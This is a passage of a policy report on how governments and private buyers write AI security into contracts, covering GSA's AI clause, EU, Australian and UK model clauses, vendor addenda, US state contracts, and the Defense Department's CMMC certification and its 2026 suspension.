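| **Factual accuracy** | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | Principles still in the text | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| **Suspension** | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
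| **Decommissioning costs** | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Cap on costs | Cap of 25 percent of the order |

Contractors first objected to the clause's scope. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies that sell to the government, wanted GSA to cover only AI that directly produces what the contract is for or makes decisions, and to exempt commercial tools with embedded AI. GSA partly agreed. It excluded contractors' internal use but expressly included document and productivity tools. The trade group ACT (2026) proposed a different limit, based on how much government data a model would process and how sensitive that data was. The final test is whether the model handles government data at all, so a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits can be subject to the same clause as one that summarizes fraud investigations.

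The flow-down requirement was more contentious. In June GSA had divided the supply chain into developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* pointed out that some of these companies might not know they were supporting a federal contract. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted that principle by dropping the four roles.

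Nvidia's argument is persuasive for confidentiality, since a company that never receives the data can't leak it, but it is much weaker for tampering. A developer can release a poisoned model, and a contractor can install it on a government system without the developer seeing any prompts. Under the final definition, that developer has no obligations under the clause. The contractor could still investigate the model before using it, but would have to rely on whatever the developer had chosen to publish.

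GSA and the industry also disagreed about open models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia worried the June draft could exclude open-source AI. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the flow-down "unworkable" for developers of open-weight models, which publish their weights but not their training data and code. GSA responded by exempting contractors from passing down the foreign-control terms for open-source components and for fully open models, which also publish their data and code. The exception doesn't cover open-weight models. It is unclear how this applies to an open-weight developer that handles no government data, because the definition of a subcontractor already seems to exclude that developer.

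The Unbiased AI Principles drew some of the sharpest criticism, and Tillipman greeted their removal from most of the clause with "Hallelujah". She told Will that the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". The term remains in a duty to provide documents and testing methods on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but objects to the test for "unsolicited ideological content" because people disagree about what counts as ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, still sees a risk that officials will use the accuracy term to pressure vendors, but a smaller one than in the earlier drafts.

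GSA did not concede every point. PSC had wanted a phased timeline, but the clause became mandatory three weeks after GSA issued it. GSA also broadened the right to suspend use of a model, which the June draft had tied to performance problems. This helps in an emergency, because an agency that suspects a leak can stop using the model before anyone has established what happened. It also lets an agency stop for reasons unrelated to security. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, told Will that several remaining terms could discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

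### Security terms and the standards they cite

Much of the argument over the clause has been about terms with little bearing on security. The accuracy term covers the model's output. The ownership terms determine who holds the rights to data, preexisting material and anything the contractor builds for the government. PSC welcomed a narrower license for the government and the protection of contractors' intellectual property, but neither makes a system harder to attack. The origin terms are partly about security, because foreign control may give another government a way to interfere with a model. But an American developer can also ship a poisoned model, so a supplier's nationality is poor evidence that its model is safe.

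The clause's security advice is in its limits on data use and access, the flow-down, the notices and the right to test. These terms mainly address the leak or misuse of government data. In March, GSA cited several federal security rules for this purpose. It took its definition of an incident from a federal security law, and it gave the incident procedures of FedRAMP, the government's program for authorizing cloud services, priority over the contract where the two conflicted. It also cited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but only as a model for system documentation.

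The March draft did not cite NIST's profile for AI developers, the British code, the OWASP list or any other main text on AI security. According to Wiley's account, the final clause cites NIST's SP 800-53 only to help define open-source components. That citation does not oblige contractors to implement the controls in SP 800-53.

A supplier could therefore have met the March terms without comparing a model's hash with the published value, testing for prompt injection or looking for poisoned training data. The draft also didn't require special protection for the weights of a general-purpose model. But it required contractors to treat any model they customized for the government as confidential, which would have covered the customized model's weights.

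An agency that wants these protections can ask for them in an individual order. The March draft expressly allowed the parties to an order to supplement or revise its paragraphs on data, privacy and model changes. For example, an agency could require the reseller to test each new version of the model against a fixed set of prompt injection attacks and send the agency the results before the new version replaces the old one. But each agency would have to write and negotiate such terms itself, and an agency without the expertise to do so would have only the basic clause.

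## Security terms in European, British, Australian and private AI contracts

Some governments publish model clauses so that buyers do not have to write their own security terms. A buyer can copy, adapt or ignore the clauses, and they bind a supplier only when it signs a contract that includes them.

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI have little official force. A group of public buyers published the first version in September 2023, according to the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*. The current version for riskier systems, the Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), carries a disclaimer that it "does not reflect an official position" of the Commission and that buyers use it at their own responsibility. Buyers annex the clauses to a procurement contract, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Model Contractual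 Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*. The clauses have no general term on damages, so the main contract has to settle what a supplier pays if poor security causes a loss.

### The EU's high-risk and lighter versions

The high-risk version is for systems that the EU's AI Act treats as a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the lighter version is for everything else. Article 8 of the high-risk version requires the supplier to achieve an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and, before delivery, to put in place at least the measures listed in Annex H.

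Annex H leaves most of the detail for the buyer to fill in. Its standard text requires the system to resist outsiders who try to alter its behavior, and lists data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. But the supplier's defenses "may include, where appropriate" measures against these, so the measures are only suggestions. If the buyer adds nothing, the only standard is the vague word "appropriate". A buyer with some expertise could add a pass mark, such as forbidding the supplier to deliver any version on which more than five of 500 prompt injection attacks chosen by the buyer succeed.

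In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells uses Article 8 as his main example of how little the 2025 revision improved the clauses. The only change he found there was a new paragraph referring to the AI Act. His criticism is fair, since the buyers who most need model clauses are those who could not write Annex H themselves.

The documentation terms are much more specific. The supplier must hand over enough technical documentation for the buyer or an outsider to assess whether the system complies. It includes:

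- any pre-trained models or tools from other companies, and the licenses or contracts that cover them
- the origin of the training data
- test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- the cybersecurity measures in place

The system must also record events automatically. The supplier keeps the logs under its control for the length of the contract and then gives them to the buyer. Real-time access to the logs is optional, so a buyer who wants to watch for an attack as it happens has to select that term.

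The buyer can audit the supplier once per calendar year or in connection with a substantial modification, and can interview staff, visit the supplier's premises and send an independent auditor. If the audit finds defects, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for fixing them, and a supplier that misses it is automatically in default. The buyer can publish the audit's conclusions. It pays for the auditor and normally reimburses the supplier's reasonable costs, but it owes the supplier nothing if the audit reveals a breach. This gives the supplier some reason to comply, though a small public body may never audit because it cannot afford an auditor.

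The incident terms are weaker. The supplier needs procedures for reporting serious incidents, and if it has reason to think that the system no longer meets the clauses, it must correct the problem immediately and tell the buyer. The clauses set no deadline in hours, while GSA's clause sets one of 72 hours. A supplier that suffered an attack could also conclude that its system still complied and that it had nothing to correct.

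The lighter version keeps the cybersecurity article and Annex H but drops many of the checks. An article-by-article comparison from the Oregon State Bar found that it requires no quality management system or formal assessment before delivery and has no audit section, so a buyer who wants to inspect the supplier has to add that right. The supplier must still correct breaches immediately. In examining the 2023 clauses, Sanchez-Graells expected most AI purchases to fall under the lighter version. If he is right, most buyers will get the same security promise as high-risk buyers but no audit provision for testing it.

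### Australia's contract template

Australia first issued AI clauses for buyers to insert in their contracts. The Australian Government Solicitor (AGS), the government's law firm, describes them in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025) as a response to the emerging risks of buying AI. A companion set, in AGS's *Cyber risk model clauses* (2025), covers cyber insurance, digital security and data protection. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* puts AI terms inside a complete contract, so the security promises come with terms on liability and termination.

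The template also has a more testable security baseline than the EU clauses. The supplier must meet the Essential Eight, a list of basic measures from Australia's signals intelligence agency that includes quick patching, multi-factor authentication and regular backups. The default is the second maturity level, which most central government bodies must also meet. The supplier must provide evidence of its assessment if asked. These measures protect the computers an AI system runs on, but they would not stop a model from following instructions hidden in an email.

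Other terms deal with the AI more directly. The supplier can use only an underlying model that the buyer has approved. It needs written permission for any change that would breach the agreed requirements, including those on the model's country of origin, who owns it and where it processes data. It must tell the buyer immediately if it knows of or suspects an "AI incident" or "AI hazard". The system must have a circuit breaker that the buyer can operate. In the version of the terms for off-the-shelf products, the supplier itself must stop the system as soon as it learns of an incident.

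The liability terms heavily favor the buyer. Unless the parties agree on a figure, the terms cap each side's liability at three times the contract price, but the cap does not apply to breaches of confidentiality, security, data or privacy obligations. Terms that a user accepts by clicking "I agree" have no effect.

Buyers still have to edit the template carefully. It contains one set of AI clauses for off-the-shelf systems and another for custom work, and buyers must delete the set that does not apply. In version 1, the off-the-shelf clause on approving a model refers to requests under clause 44.3, which is in the custom set. A buyer of an off-the-shelf system who follows the instructions therefore deletes a clause that the approval term relies on. A court might well work out what the parties meant, but the supplier would have grounds to dispute the term.

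### Britain's reliance on general contracts

British guidance concentrates on finding out whether a supplier uses AI. The UK Government's *PPN 017 Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement*, a policy note for central government, has applied to new procurements since February 24, 2025. It offers optional questions for buyers to put to bidders "for information only". It also advises buyers to consult their security colleagues before starting purchases that raise national security concerns.

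An older document, Crown Commercial Service's *Buyer's Guidance*, contains no AI security clauses. It directs buyers to the terms of existing purchasing agreements and to other publications, including the Office for AI's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, which sets out principles.

The binding terms therefore come from general contracts. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government Standard Contracts for Procurement*, central government bodies should normally use one of three standard contracts when no existing purchasing agreement is suitable. The middle one, for purchases of up to about £20 million, has fixed core terms and optional schedules. Under the guidance to the UK Government's *Mid-Tier Contract* (2026), the buyer chooses the schedules before advertising the contract and can add special terms. A British buyer could use a special term to require compliance with the European standard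 that grew out of Britain's own code, but would have to do so on its own initiative.

| | EU, high-risk | EU, lighter | Australia, cloud template | UK guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cybersecurity** | "Appropriate" level, plus measures the buyer lists | Same as high-risk | Essential Eight and government security policies | Early advice from security staff on sensitive purchases |
| **Documentation** | Technical file, instructions and logs | Technical file, instructions and logs | Logs at all times, and reports within 10 business days of a request | Optional questions about the supplier's use of AI |
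| **Audit** | Once a year or for a substantial modification | No audit section | On reasonable notice, with no yearly limit | Depends on the contract and schedules the buyer chooses |
| **Incidents** | Reporting procedures, immediate correction and notice to the buyer | Immediate correction | Immediate notice, and a circuit breaker | Depends on the contract and schedules the buyer chooses |

As written, Australia's terms are the strongest of the four on incidents and liability, and the EU's high-risk version is the most detailed on how the supplier built the system. Neither is compulsory. In *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) expect other customers to follow the Australian clauses at least in part, which would extend them to private contracts. The Oregon State Bar's article recommends the EU clauses to company lawyers as a source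 of wording, but warns that even the lighter version may be excessive for a tool that drafts marketing copy.

### Questionnaires and addenda in private contracts

Most organizations buy their AI, but most do not treat procurement as a way to control it, according to *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) by techUK, the British technology trade association. A private buyer that does want control usually starts by sending the vendor a security questionnaire before the sale. The buyer might ask whether the vendor trains models on customers' data, who can read the prompts and how the vendor tests for prompt injection.

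The answers help a buyer choose between vendors, but they may be hard to enforce later. Many contracts include an "entire agreement" clause, under which the signed text replaces whatever the parties told each other earlier. If a vendor answers that it deletes prompts after 30 days but the contract doesn't mention deletion, the buyer may have no contractual right to it. The buyer can prevent this by attaching the answers to the contract and having the vendor promise that they are true and will stay true.

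Such promises usually go in an addendum, a short document that adds to the vendor's main agreement. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) reports that AI terms supplementing vendor agreements are becoming more common, and compares this with the spread of data processing terms a few years ago. The Society for Computers and Law (SCL) published early wording in its *AI Clauses Project* (2023). One sample clause makes the supplier responsible for having the necessary permissions and licenses for its training data, and the drafting notes tell the customer to consider where the data came from. This mainly protects the customer from copyright claims rather than from poisoned data, which can still be properly licensed.

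A security addendum would need different terms. It could require the vendor to report a breach within 24 hours and give notice before replacing the model, and it could let the customer run its own attacks on a test copy. Like GSA's clause, it should also take precedence over the vendor's standard terms.

### Why small customers accept the provider's terms

Suppose a firm with 40 employees pays a large model provider $30,000 a year and asks for an addendum like this. If the provider's lawyers and engineers spend 20 hours on the request at $400 an hour, it costs $8,000, more than a quarter of the customer's annual fee. If the provider agreed, it would also have to keep track for years that this customer gets notice within 24 hours and everyone else within 72. If it refuses, it loses at most a $30,000-a-year account, and the customer may well stay anyway.

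Audit rights are even harder to get. A provider with 100,000 business customers cannot let each one interview its staff and inspect its data centers, and that many visitors would itself be a security risk. The provider is more likely to offer every customer the same certificate or auditor's report.

The provider also has a good reason to limit its liability. All its customers use the same few models, so a single flaw could harm thousands of them at once, and unlimited liability to each could bankrupt it. Software contracts commonly cap liability at one year's fees. If a leak costs the small firm $600,000, a cap of $30,000 lets it recover at most 5 percent of the loss. Under the Australian template, the cap would not apply to a breach of the supplier's security obligations, so the firm could claim the whole loss, but a firm of this size lacks the bargaining power to insist on those terms.

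Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, advice for public buyers from a nonprofit that works on government contracting, makes the same distinction. Buyers of a customized system can write their requirements into the contract, while buyers of an off-the-shelf product can compare the vendor's standard license with their needs to find what is missing. It also warns that demands a vendor cannot meet may lead to long negotiations or no contract at all. For a small customer, the comparison is probably more useful than a model clause. If the provider's terms allow it to keep prompts for longer than the customer can accept, the customer can choose another provider or stop staff from sending the provider confidential files.

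### How US states buy AI

Public buyers are larger, but their contracts often contain little about AI security either. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, analyzed state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It describes the sample as "thousands" of contracts in one place and as more than 1,000 in another. It classed 77 percent of the provisions as boilerplate. Only 3.0 percent addressed cybersecurity, 5.3 percent addressed transparency, and 2.4 percent addressed fairness and accountability.

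These figures count provisions, not contracts, so they do not mean that 97 percent of the contracts lacked security terms. A contract of 100 provisions with three strict ones on security could protect a state well. The figures also do not measure enforcement, and the three states may not represent the other 47. The figures are still good evidence that buyers mostly reuse general wording, which is unlikely to deal with threats such as data poisoning.

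Kim and Kesari also describe two ways AI reaches governments without a new negotiation. One is the renewal of a broader technology contract that now includes AI features. A city that bought permit software in 2019 may have a chatbot by 2026, under terms that nobody wrote for one. A clause that applies only to purchases of "AI systems" might not cover it, so the wording should include AI features whenever the vendor adds them. Renewal is also one of the few times an existing customer can credibly threaten to leave. Kim and Kesari want states to require an AI fact sheet from vendors both when awarding a contract and when renewing it.

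The other route is cooperative purchasing, in which one state runs the competition and negotiates a contract that other states and local governments can adopt. This could solve the small customer's problem, because a town of 5,000 people gets the terms a large state negotiated. But if the lead state forgets to require breach notices, no government that adopts the contract unchanged will be entitled to them under it. Some of the contracts in the study run for a decade or more, so the omission can last for years.

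Neither route helps when an employee signs up for a free chatbot and pastes in a resident's medical records. The provider's standard terms then apply, and no procurement officer has read them. A better model clause would not help, because there is no negotiated contract to put it in. The agency has to rely on its own controls, such as blocking unapproved services on its network and giving staff an approved tool they are willing to use.

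## Certification as a condition of winning defense contracts

The US Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War, has gone further than most buyers. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a company must show that it meets a set of security requirements before it can win a contract. For sensitive work, the department planned to have an independent assessor confirm this. CMMC covers ordinary cybersecurity and has no controls specific to AI, but Congress has told the department to build its AI security rules on existing schemes such as CMMC as far as feasible. In July 2026 the department suspended the requirement for independent assessments, which leaves the basis for those rules uncertain.

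### The data CMMC protects and its three levels

CMMC protects two kinds of unclassified information. Federal contract information, such as a delivery schedule, is information not meant for the public that the government provides or a company produces under a contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to restrict its handling. Technical drawings of a weapon part would usually qualify. eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) applies to contractors and subcontractors that process, store or transmit either kind on their own systems. Purchases that consist only of commercial off-the-shelf products are exempt.

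Most of the security requirements are older than CMMC, and only its top level added new controls. According to the Government Accountability Office's audit for Congress, *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the federal government has required 15 basic controls for contract information since 2016, and the Defense Department has required 110 for CUI. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently implement the controls for CUI. The department created CMMC the following year to check that contractors were implementing them.

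| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Federal contract information | CUI | Critical CUI |
| **Controls** | 15 | 110 | The same 110 plus 24 more |
| **Check in the full program** | Self-assessment every year | Independent assessment every three years if the CUI is defense-related, otherwise self-assessment | Assessment by government staff every three years |
| **Check during the suspension** | Self-assessment every year | Self-assessment every three years | No Level 3 requirement |

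The 110 controls come from NIST's Special Publication 800-171, Revision 2, and fall into 14 families, according to the Department of Defense's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*. They include scanning systems for vulnerabilities, limiting failed login attempts and escorting visitors.

The program manager who needs a product or service chooses the certification level, based on the information the contractor will handle, and the contracting officer states it in the call for bids. Each bidder assesses its own systems or undergoes an outside assessment. The result goes into a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System, and a senior official at the company affirms every year that it still complies. Under the contract rule in the Federal Register (2025), the contracting officer checks the bidder's status in that database and cannot award the contract to a bidder without the required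 status. The department can therefore enforce the requirement before the award, whereas a buyer relying on an ordinary contract clause has to discover a breach and pursue the supplier afterward.

### How the score decides who is eligible

At Level 2, an assessor marks each control as met, not met or not applicable. Most controls have several parts, and the company must satisfy every applicable part to get credit. Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the evidence must be final, so a draft policy does not count. But a "temporary deficiency" counts as met if the company has a plan to fix it and can show progress. This is reasonable for a server waiting for a patch, but a company that assesses itself also decides which of its own deficiencies are temporary.

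The score starts at 110, and the assessor subtracts points for each unmet control:

- Five points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI
- Three points if the effect is specific and confined
- One point if the effect is limited or indirect

Two controls allow partial credit. A company loses five points if nobody uses multi-factor authentication, but three if only remote and privileged users do. It loses five points for having no encryption and three for encryption that has not passed the federal government's validation tests. An up-to-date security plan has no point value, but the assessor cannot complete the assessment without one. Of the remaining controls, 42 are worth five points, 14 are worth three and 51 are worth one. A company with a security plan and nothing else would therefore score −203.

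A company that scores below 110 can still receive conditional status, which makes it eligible for contracts while it fixes the remaining gaps. CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, a copy of the relevant rule, gives the minimum score as 80% of 110, or 88 points. The company can postpone only one-point controls and the replacement of unvalidated encryption. Some one-point controls must still be in place from the start. *CMMC Update* (Snodgrass, 2025) explains that these controls also belong to Level 1 and that missing any one of them is an automatic failure.

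These hypothetical companies have no gaps other than the ones listed:

| Gap | Score | Share of 110 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 one-point controls that the company may postpone | 88 | 80% | Conditional status |
| 23 one-point controls that the company may postpone | 87 | 79% | No status |
| Encryption without federal validation | 107 | 97% | Conditional status |
| Multi-factor authentication only for remote and privileged users | 107 | 97% | No status |
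| No vulnerability scanning | 105 | 95% | No status |
| No escort for visitors | 109 | 99% | No status |

A company with 109 points can therefore be ineligible while another with 88 wins the contract. This mostly makes sense, because one serious gap can do more harm than many minor ones, but the visitor rule is hard to defend on that basis. Conditional status lasts up to 180 days, so a company with 22 security gaps could hold sensitive drawings for that long.

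Level 3 is stricter. A company needs all 110 points at Level 2 before the government will begin the Level 3 assessment, which covers 24 additional controls worth one point each.

This is much more precise than the promises of "appropriate" or "proportionate" security in many AI documents. But precision doesn't help if the scorer is careless or dishonest, so the department wanted outsiders to do the scoring.

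### The suspension of independent assessments

The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, mostly with self-assessments. Phase 2, a year later, would have made independent assessment a condition of winning many Level 2 contracts. Level 3 assessments would have become standard in November 2027, with full coverage in November 2028.

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase 2. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* reports that the suspension memorandum, dated July 10, also halted the later phases. Michael Duffey, the department's acquisition chief, told staff in a companion memo to remove requirements for independent and Level 3 assessments from calls for bids. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), staff must also remove them from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change.

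The duty to protect the data did not change. According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, contractors must still implement the controls, assess themselves and affirm the results, and the department will carry out "select government-led assessments". NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, a white paper for contractors, argues that enforcement now depends more on accurate self-assessments. Signed affirmations are statements to the government, which can take legal action if they are false.

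The department gave three main reasons for the suspension: a shortage of assessors, the cost of compliance and the risk that small companies would stop selling to it. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that more than 100,000 companies needed independent assessments and only about 100 assessors were approved to do them.

Those "assessors" are organizations that may each employ several people. In December 2025, GAO counted 92 authorized organizations and 633 certified individuals, 290 of whom could lead an assessment. If 100,000 companies each needed an assessment every three years, the organizations would have to complete about 33,000 a year, or roughly seven a week each. Each qualified leader would have to run about 115 a year. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who estimated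 in May that the department needed thousands of assessors.

But most of those companies did not need a certificate on November 10. They would have needed one when they bid for new contracts, and the department could have postponed the requirement on a particular contract until the option period. The shortage is therefore a strong argument for a slower schedule but a weak one for ending independent assessments, which Davies and Duffey did not rule out. The problem was also foreseeable, since GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials had told GAO that they could manage such risks with waivers, but heavy use of waivers would have undermined the purpose of checking.

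The argument about cost is harder to judge. Davies cited Small Business Administration data suggesting that the later phases could cost small and medium-sized companies more than $7 billion a year. The Defense Department estimates that an assessment costs between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. Even if 100,000 companies each paid the highest amount every three years, the total would be about $3.9 billion a year. The $7 billion therefore seems to cover more than assessments, and part of it may be the cost of implementing the controls.

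Companies that handle CUI already had to implement the controls. If the suspension saves a company the cost of installing multi-factor authentication, that company was not meeting its existing obligations. Complaints about the cost of proving compliance are fairer. According to DefenseScoop, the main hurdle is often updating internal processes and responsibilities to show compliance, rather than adding new security. A company with 12 employees may have nobody to do this work.

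Some small companies would plausibly leave the market. Small companies make up roughly three-quarters of the department's suppliers, and GAO warned that the cost might persuade some to stop bidding. But GAO did not estimate how many, and much of the other evidence comes from companies that would have had to pay. Duffey argued that the pause would keep companies in the market "at a time when we need them most".

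### The case for independent checks

The main argument against the suspension is that the department has already tried self-assessment. It created CMMC because of its inspector general's findings in 2019. In the survey of defense suppliers that Schoemaker cites, far more claimed to comply than met the minimum. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a similar problem in more recent surveys. The vendors Kiteworks and CyberSheath conducted those surveys, and both have a commercial interest in contractors' worries about compliance.

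In comments on the draft rule, MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, called independent, in-person audits a "fundamental necessity". In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Katie Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer at the department, opposed loosening the standard after the suspension and argued for improving the program instead.

Davies replies that a certificate shows only whether a company complied on the day of the assessment. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she told a conference in September, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). She wants continuous checks that keep pace with attackers. She also pointed out that CMMC protects data but does nothing to keep a factory's production line running during an attack.

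Both criticisms are fair, but neither is a reason to prefer self-assessment. A Level 2 self-assessment also happens only once every three years, so it becomes outdated just as quickly as an independent one, and the company has more freedom to rate itself too favorably. The annual affirmation helps only if the official who signs it has looked at the systems again.

Assessing a random sample of companies would be a cheaper way to keep some independent checking. If government assessors visited 2 percent of 100,000 companies each year, they would carry out 2,000 assessments instead of 33,000. Most companies would go years without a visit, but none could be sure of avoiding one. The department's "select" assessments could work the same way if companies could not predict whom the assessors would visit and a false score had serious consequences.

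### The consultation and the task force

The department set up a task force to review CMMC within 60 days and asked the industry for comments by August 14. The department's questions included how to use existing commercial security products and make better use of self-attestation, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government. Davies said more than 1,100 responses arrived, with over 10,000 pages of documents, and that more than half of the responses supported the pause and some degree of reform.

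That majority is weak evidence that the suspension is good for security. Companies that find CMMC expensive had the strongest reason to reply, and a response from a large association counts the same as one from a single company. The assessors, who lose business under the suspension, asked how the department would now prove that its suppliers follow the rules. Davies acknowledged that the department still had to resolve this.

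Many of the other responses were compatible with keeping independent checks. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, supported cutting unnecessary costs, duplicate documents and inconsistent interpretations of the controls. EDUCAUSE, a university technology association, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts (Cummings, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, 2026). PSC, a contractors' association, wanted the department "to improve execution, not to postpone or weaken the requirements", according to Secureframe's *News updates 2026* (2026).

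Several groups blamed the way the government labels its data. If an office marks a harmless document as CUI, every subcontractor that receives it may need Level 2. Some prime contractors also impose CMMC on all their subcontractors, including those that never handle CUI. Correcting these practices would be one of the better reforms, because it would reduce demand for assessors without weakening checks on companies that hold sensitive data.

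Davies promised in July to publish the task force's report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address long-standing problems with CMMC. The department's website still describes the program as paused in Phase 1.

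### The AI security framework in section 1513

Congress had turned to CMMC for AI security seven months before the suspension. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, orders the Defense Department to develop a security framework for AI and require contractors to follow it. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

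CMMC alone would not cover many AI models, because it applies only to systems connected with the two kinds of protected information. The definition of CUI excludes information that a company keeps on its own systems and did not receive from an agency or create for one. A developer that trained a general-purpose model for the commercial market could therefore keep the weights on a computer outside CMMC's scope, even if it later sold the model to the department.

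Section 1513 closes much of this gap by covering the AI system itself. It applies to any AI or machine learning system the department acquires, along with its source code, model weights, algorithms, development data and the software used to evaluate its trustworthiness. It covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host such systems under a contract or other agreement with the department.

That last condition could exclude important companies. A developer that sells its model only through a reseller has no agreement with the department, so it appears to fall outside the definition. The department could fix this with a flow-down term, if the developer would accept one.

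The framework must cover most of the main threats to AI systems, including data poisoning, tampering, theft and insiders who misuse their access. It must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The department must prioritize the most capable systems, which skilled attackers are most likely to want. The strictest requirements must protect those systems about as well as national security systems, the government's term for computers used for purposes such as intelligence and military command. This is far more demanding than the general advice to protect weights in proportion to the risk.

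The department must amend its procurement regulations (the DFARS) "or take other similar action" to make the framework binding. The law requires it to build on its existing cybersecurity frameworks, including CMMC, only "to the maximum extent feasible", so it could put the AI requirements in a separate contract clause if CMMC remained suspended or disappeared. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) describes a stricter requirement, in which the department must also incorporate the framework into CMMC.

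Under the law, the department must also consider what the requirements would cost and weigh the harm of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks. The law gives no formula for this comparison. Suppose that requiring two people to approve every export of model weights would delay a project by three weeks. One official could reject the rule because of the delay, while another could accept it because a single theft would give an adversary a permanent copy of the model. The department must also tailor the requirements to each company's work as far as practicable. For example, a company that only hosts a finished model should not have to meet rules about training data.

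Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It required only a status update to the congressional defense committees, due on June 16, 2026, which the department does not have to publish. CMMC took almost six years to go from a provision in the 2020 defense authorization act to its first phase. At that pace, the AI requirements would not begin until late 2031.

### AI rules without independent assessors

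The suspension does not repeal section 1513, and a contract clause could require companies to protect model weights without any certificate. But if the department added AI controls to CMMC in its current form, companies would assess themselves on those controls too. These assessments would probably be less reliable than those for ordinary security, because an IT manager can easily check whether multi-factor authentication is on but may not know how to tell whether training data contains poisoned examples.

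The suspension also removed Level 3, the part of CMMC most useful for protecting advanced models. Its government assessors and extra controls against sophisticated attackers make it the closest existing match for the strict protection Congress wants for the most capable systems.

However, the reasons for suspending CMMC are much weaker for these systems. If 20 companies supplied the department's most capable models, government staff could assess each company every year. A $117,768 bill would be trivial for a large AI developer, though it could be a serious expense for a ten-person startup that makes image recognition software for drones. The department could therefore require government assessments for the few most capable systems and use self-assessment with random checks for the rest. This would fit the law's instruction to match security to risk.

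The department would still need people who understand the requirements. By September 2025, only 267 members of its acquisition workforce had completed the introductory online CMMC course, which about 113,000 would need to take to meet the program office's goal. Few people in that workforce are likely to know how to choose security requirements for an AI model.

Keeping the requirements current would also be difficult. NIST replaced Revision 2 of its 110 controls in May 2024, but the department still uses it. GAO reports that updating assessors' training and exam materials could take up to a year after the department finalizes a change. That delay is tolerable for rules about visitors and passwords but would be much more dangerous for AI controls, because attackers could have more than a year to exploit a new technique before any assessor had to look for it.

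## Penalties for breach and for false security statements

As long as CMMC relies on self-assessment, a contractor that overstates its security faces no penalty unless the government discovers the overstatement and acts on it. The consequences range from a written demand for a correction to a fraud case that costs the contractor several times what the government lost.

### What a buyer can do under the contract

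Suppose a supplier promised to test each new version of a chatbot against prompt injection attacks and has stopped doing so. In rough order of severity, a government buyer could:

1. Demand a correction by a set date. This costs the supplier only the work it had already promised to do.
2. Withhold payment for work that does not meet the contract. This has little effect if the agency paid for the year in advance.
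3. Suspend use of the chatbot, if the contract allows it, as GSA's clause does. This protects the agency immediately, but its staff lose the tool.
4. Terminate the contract and claim its costs, up to any cap, such as the one GSA's clause places on decommissioning costs.
5. Exclude the company from future government contracts for a period. A supplier that earns most of its income from agencies may fear this more than any fine.

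An administration can also restrict a supplier by designating it a supply chain risk to national security, as the Trump administration did with the AI developer Anthropic. According to Law360's *Top Gov't Contracting Cases To Watch In The 2nd Half Of 2026* (2026), federal courts were likely to decide later that year whether the administration had overstepped its powers.

The harsher remedies also hurt the buyer. An agency that has built its work around one chatbot will hesitate to terminate the contract over missing tests, and the supplier knows it. Suing for damages may also achieve little, because if nobody has attacked the chatbot, the agency may struggle to show that the missing tests caused it a financial loss.

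Agencies and suppliers tend to settle milder disputes by private letter, so it is hard to know how often buyers use each remedy. The clearest cybersecurity figures are for the most severe consequence, liability for false claims.

### How the False Claims Act applies to security

The False Claims Act is a US law from the Civil War era against contractors that defraud the government. To win a cybersecurity case, the government has to establish three things:

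- The claim for payment was false. The company may have lied about its security, or it may have sent a bill that implied it was meeting the contract's security requirements when it was not.
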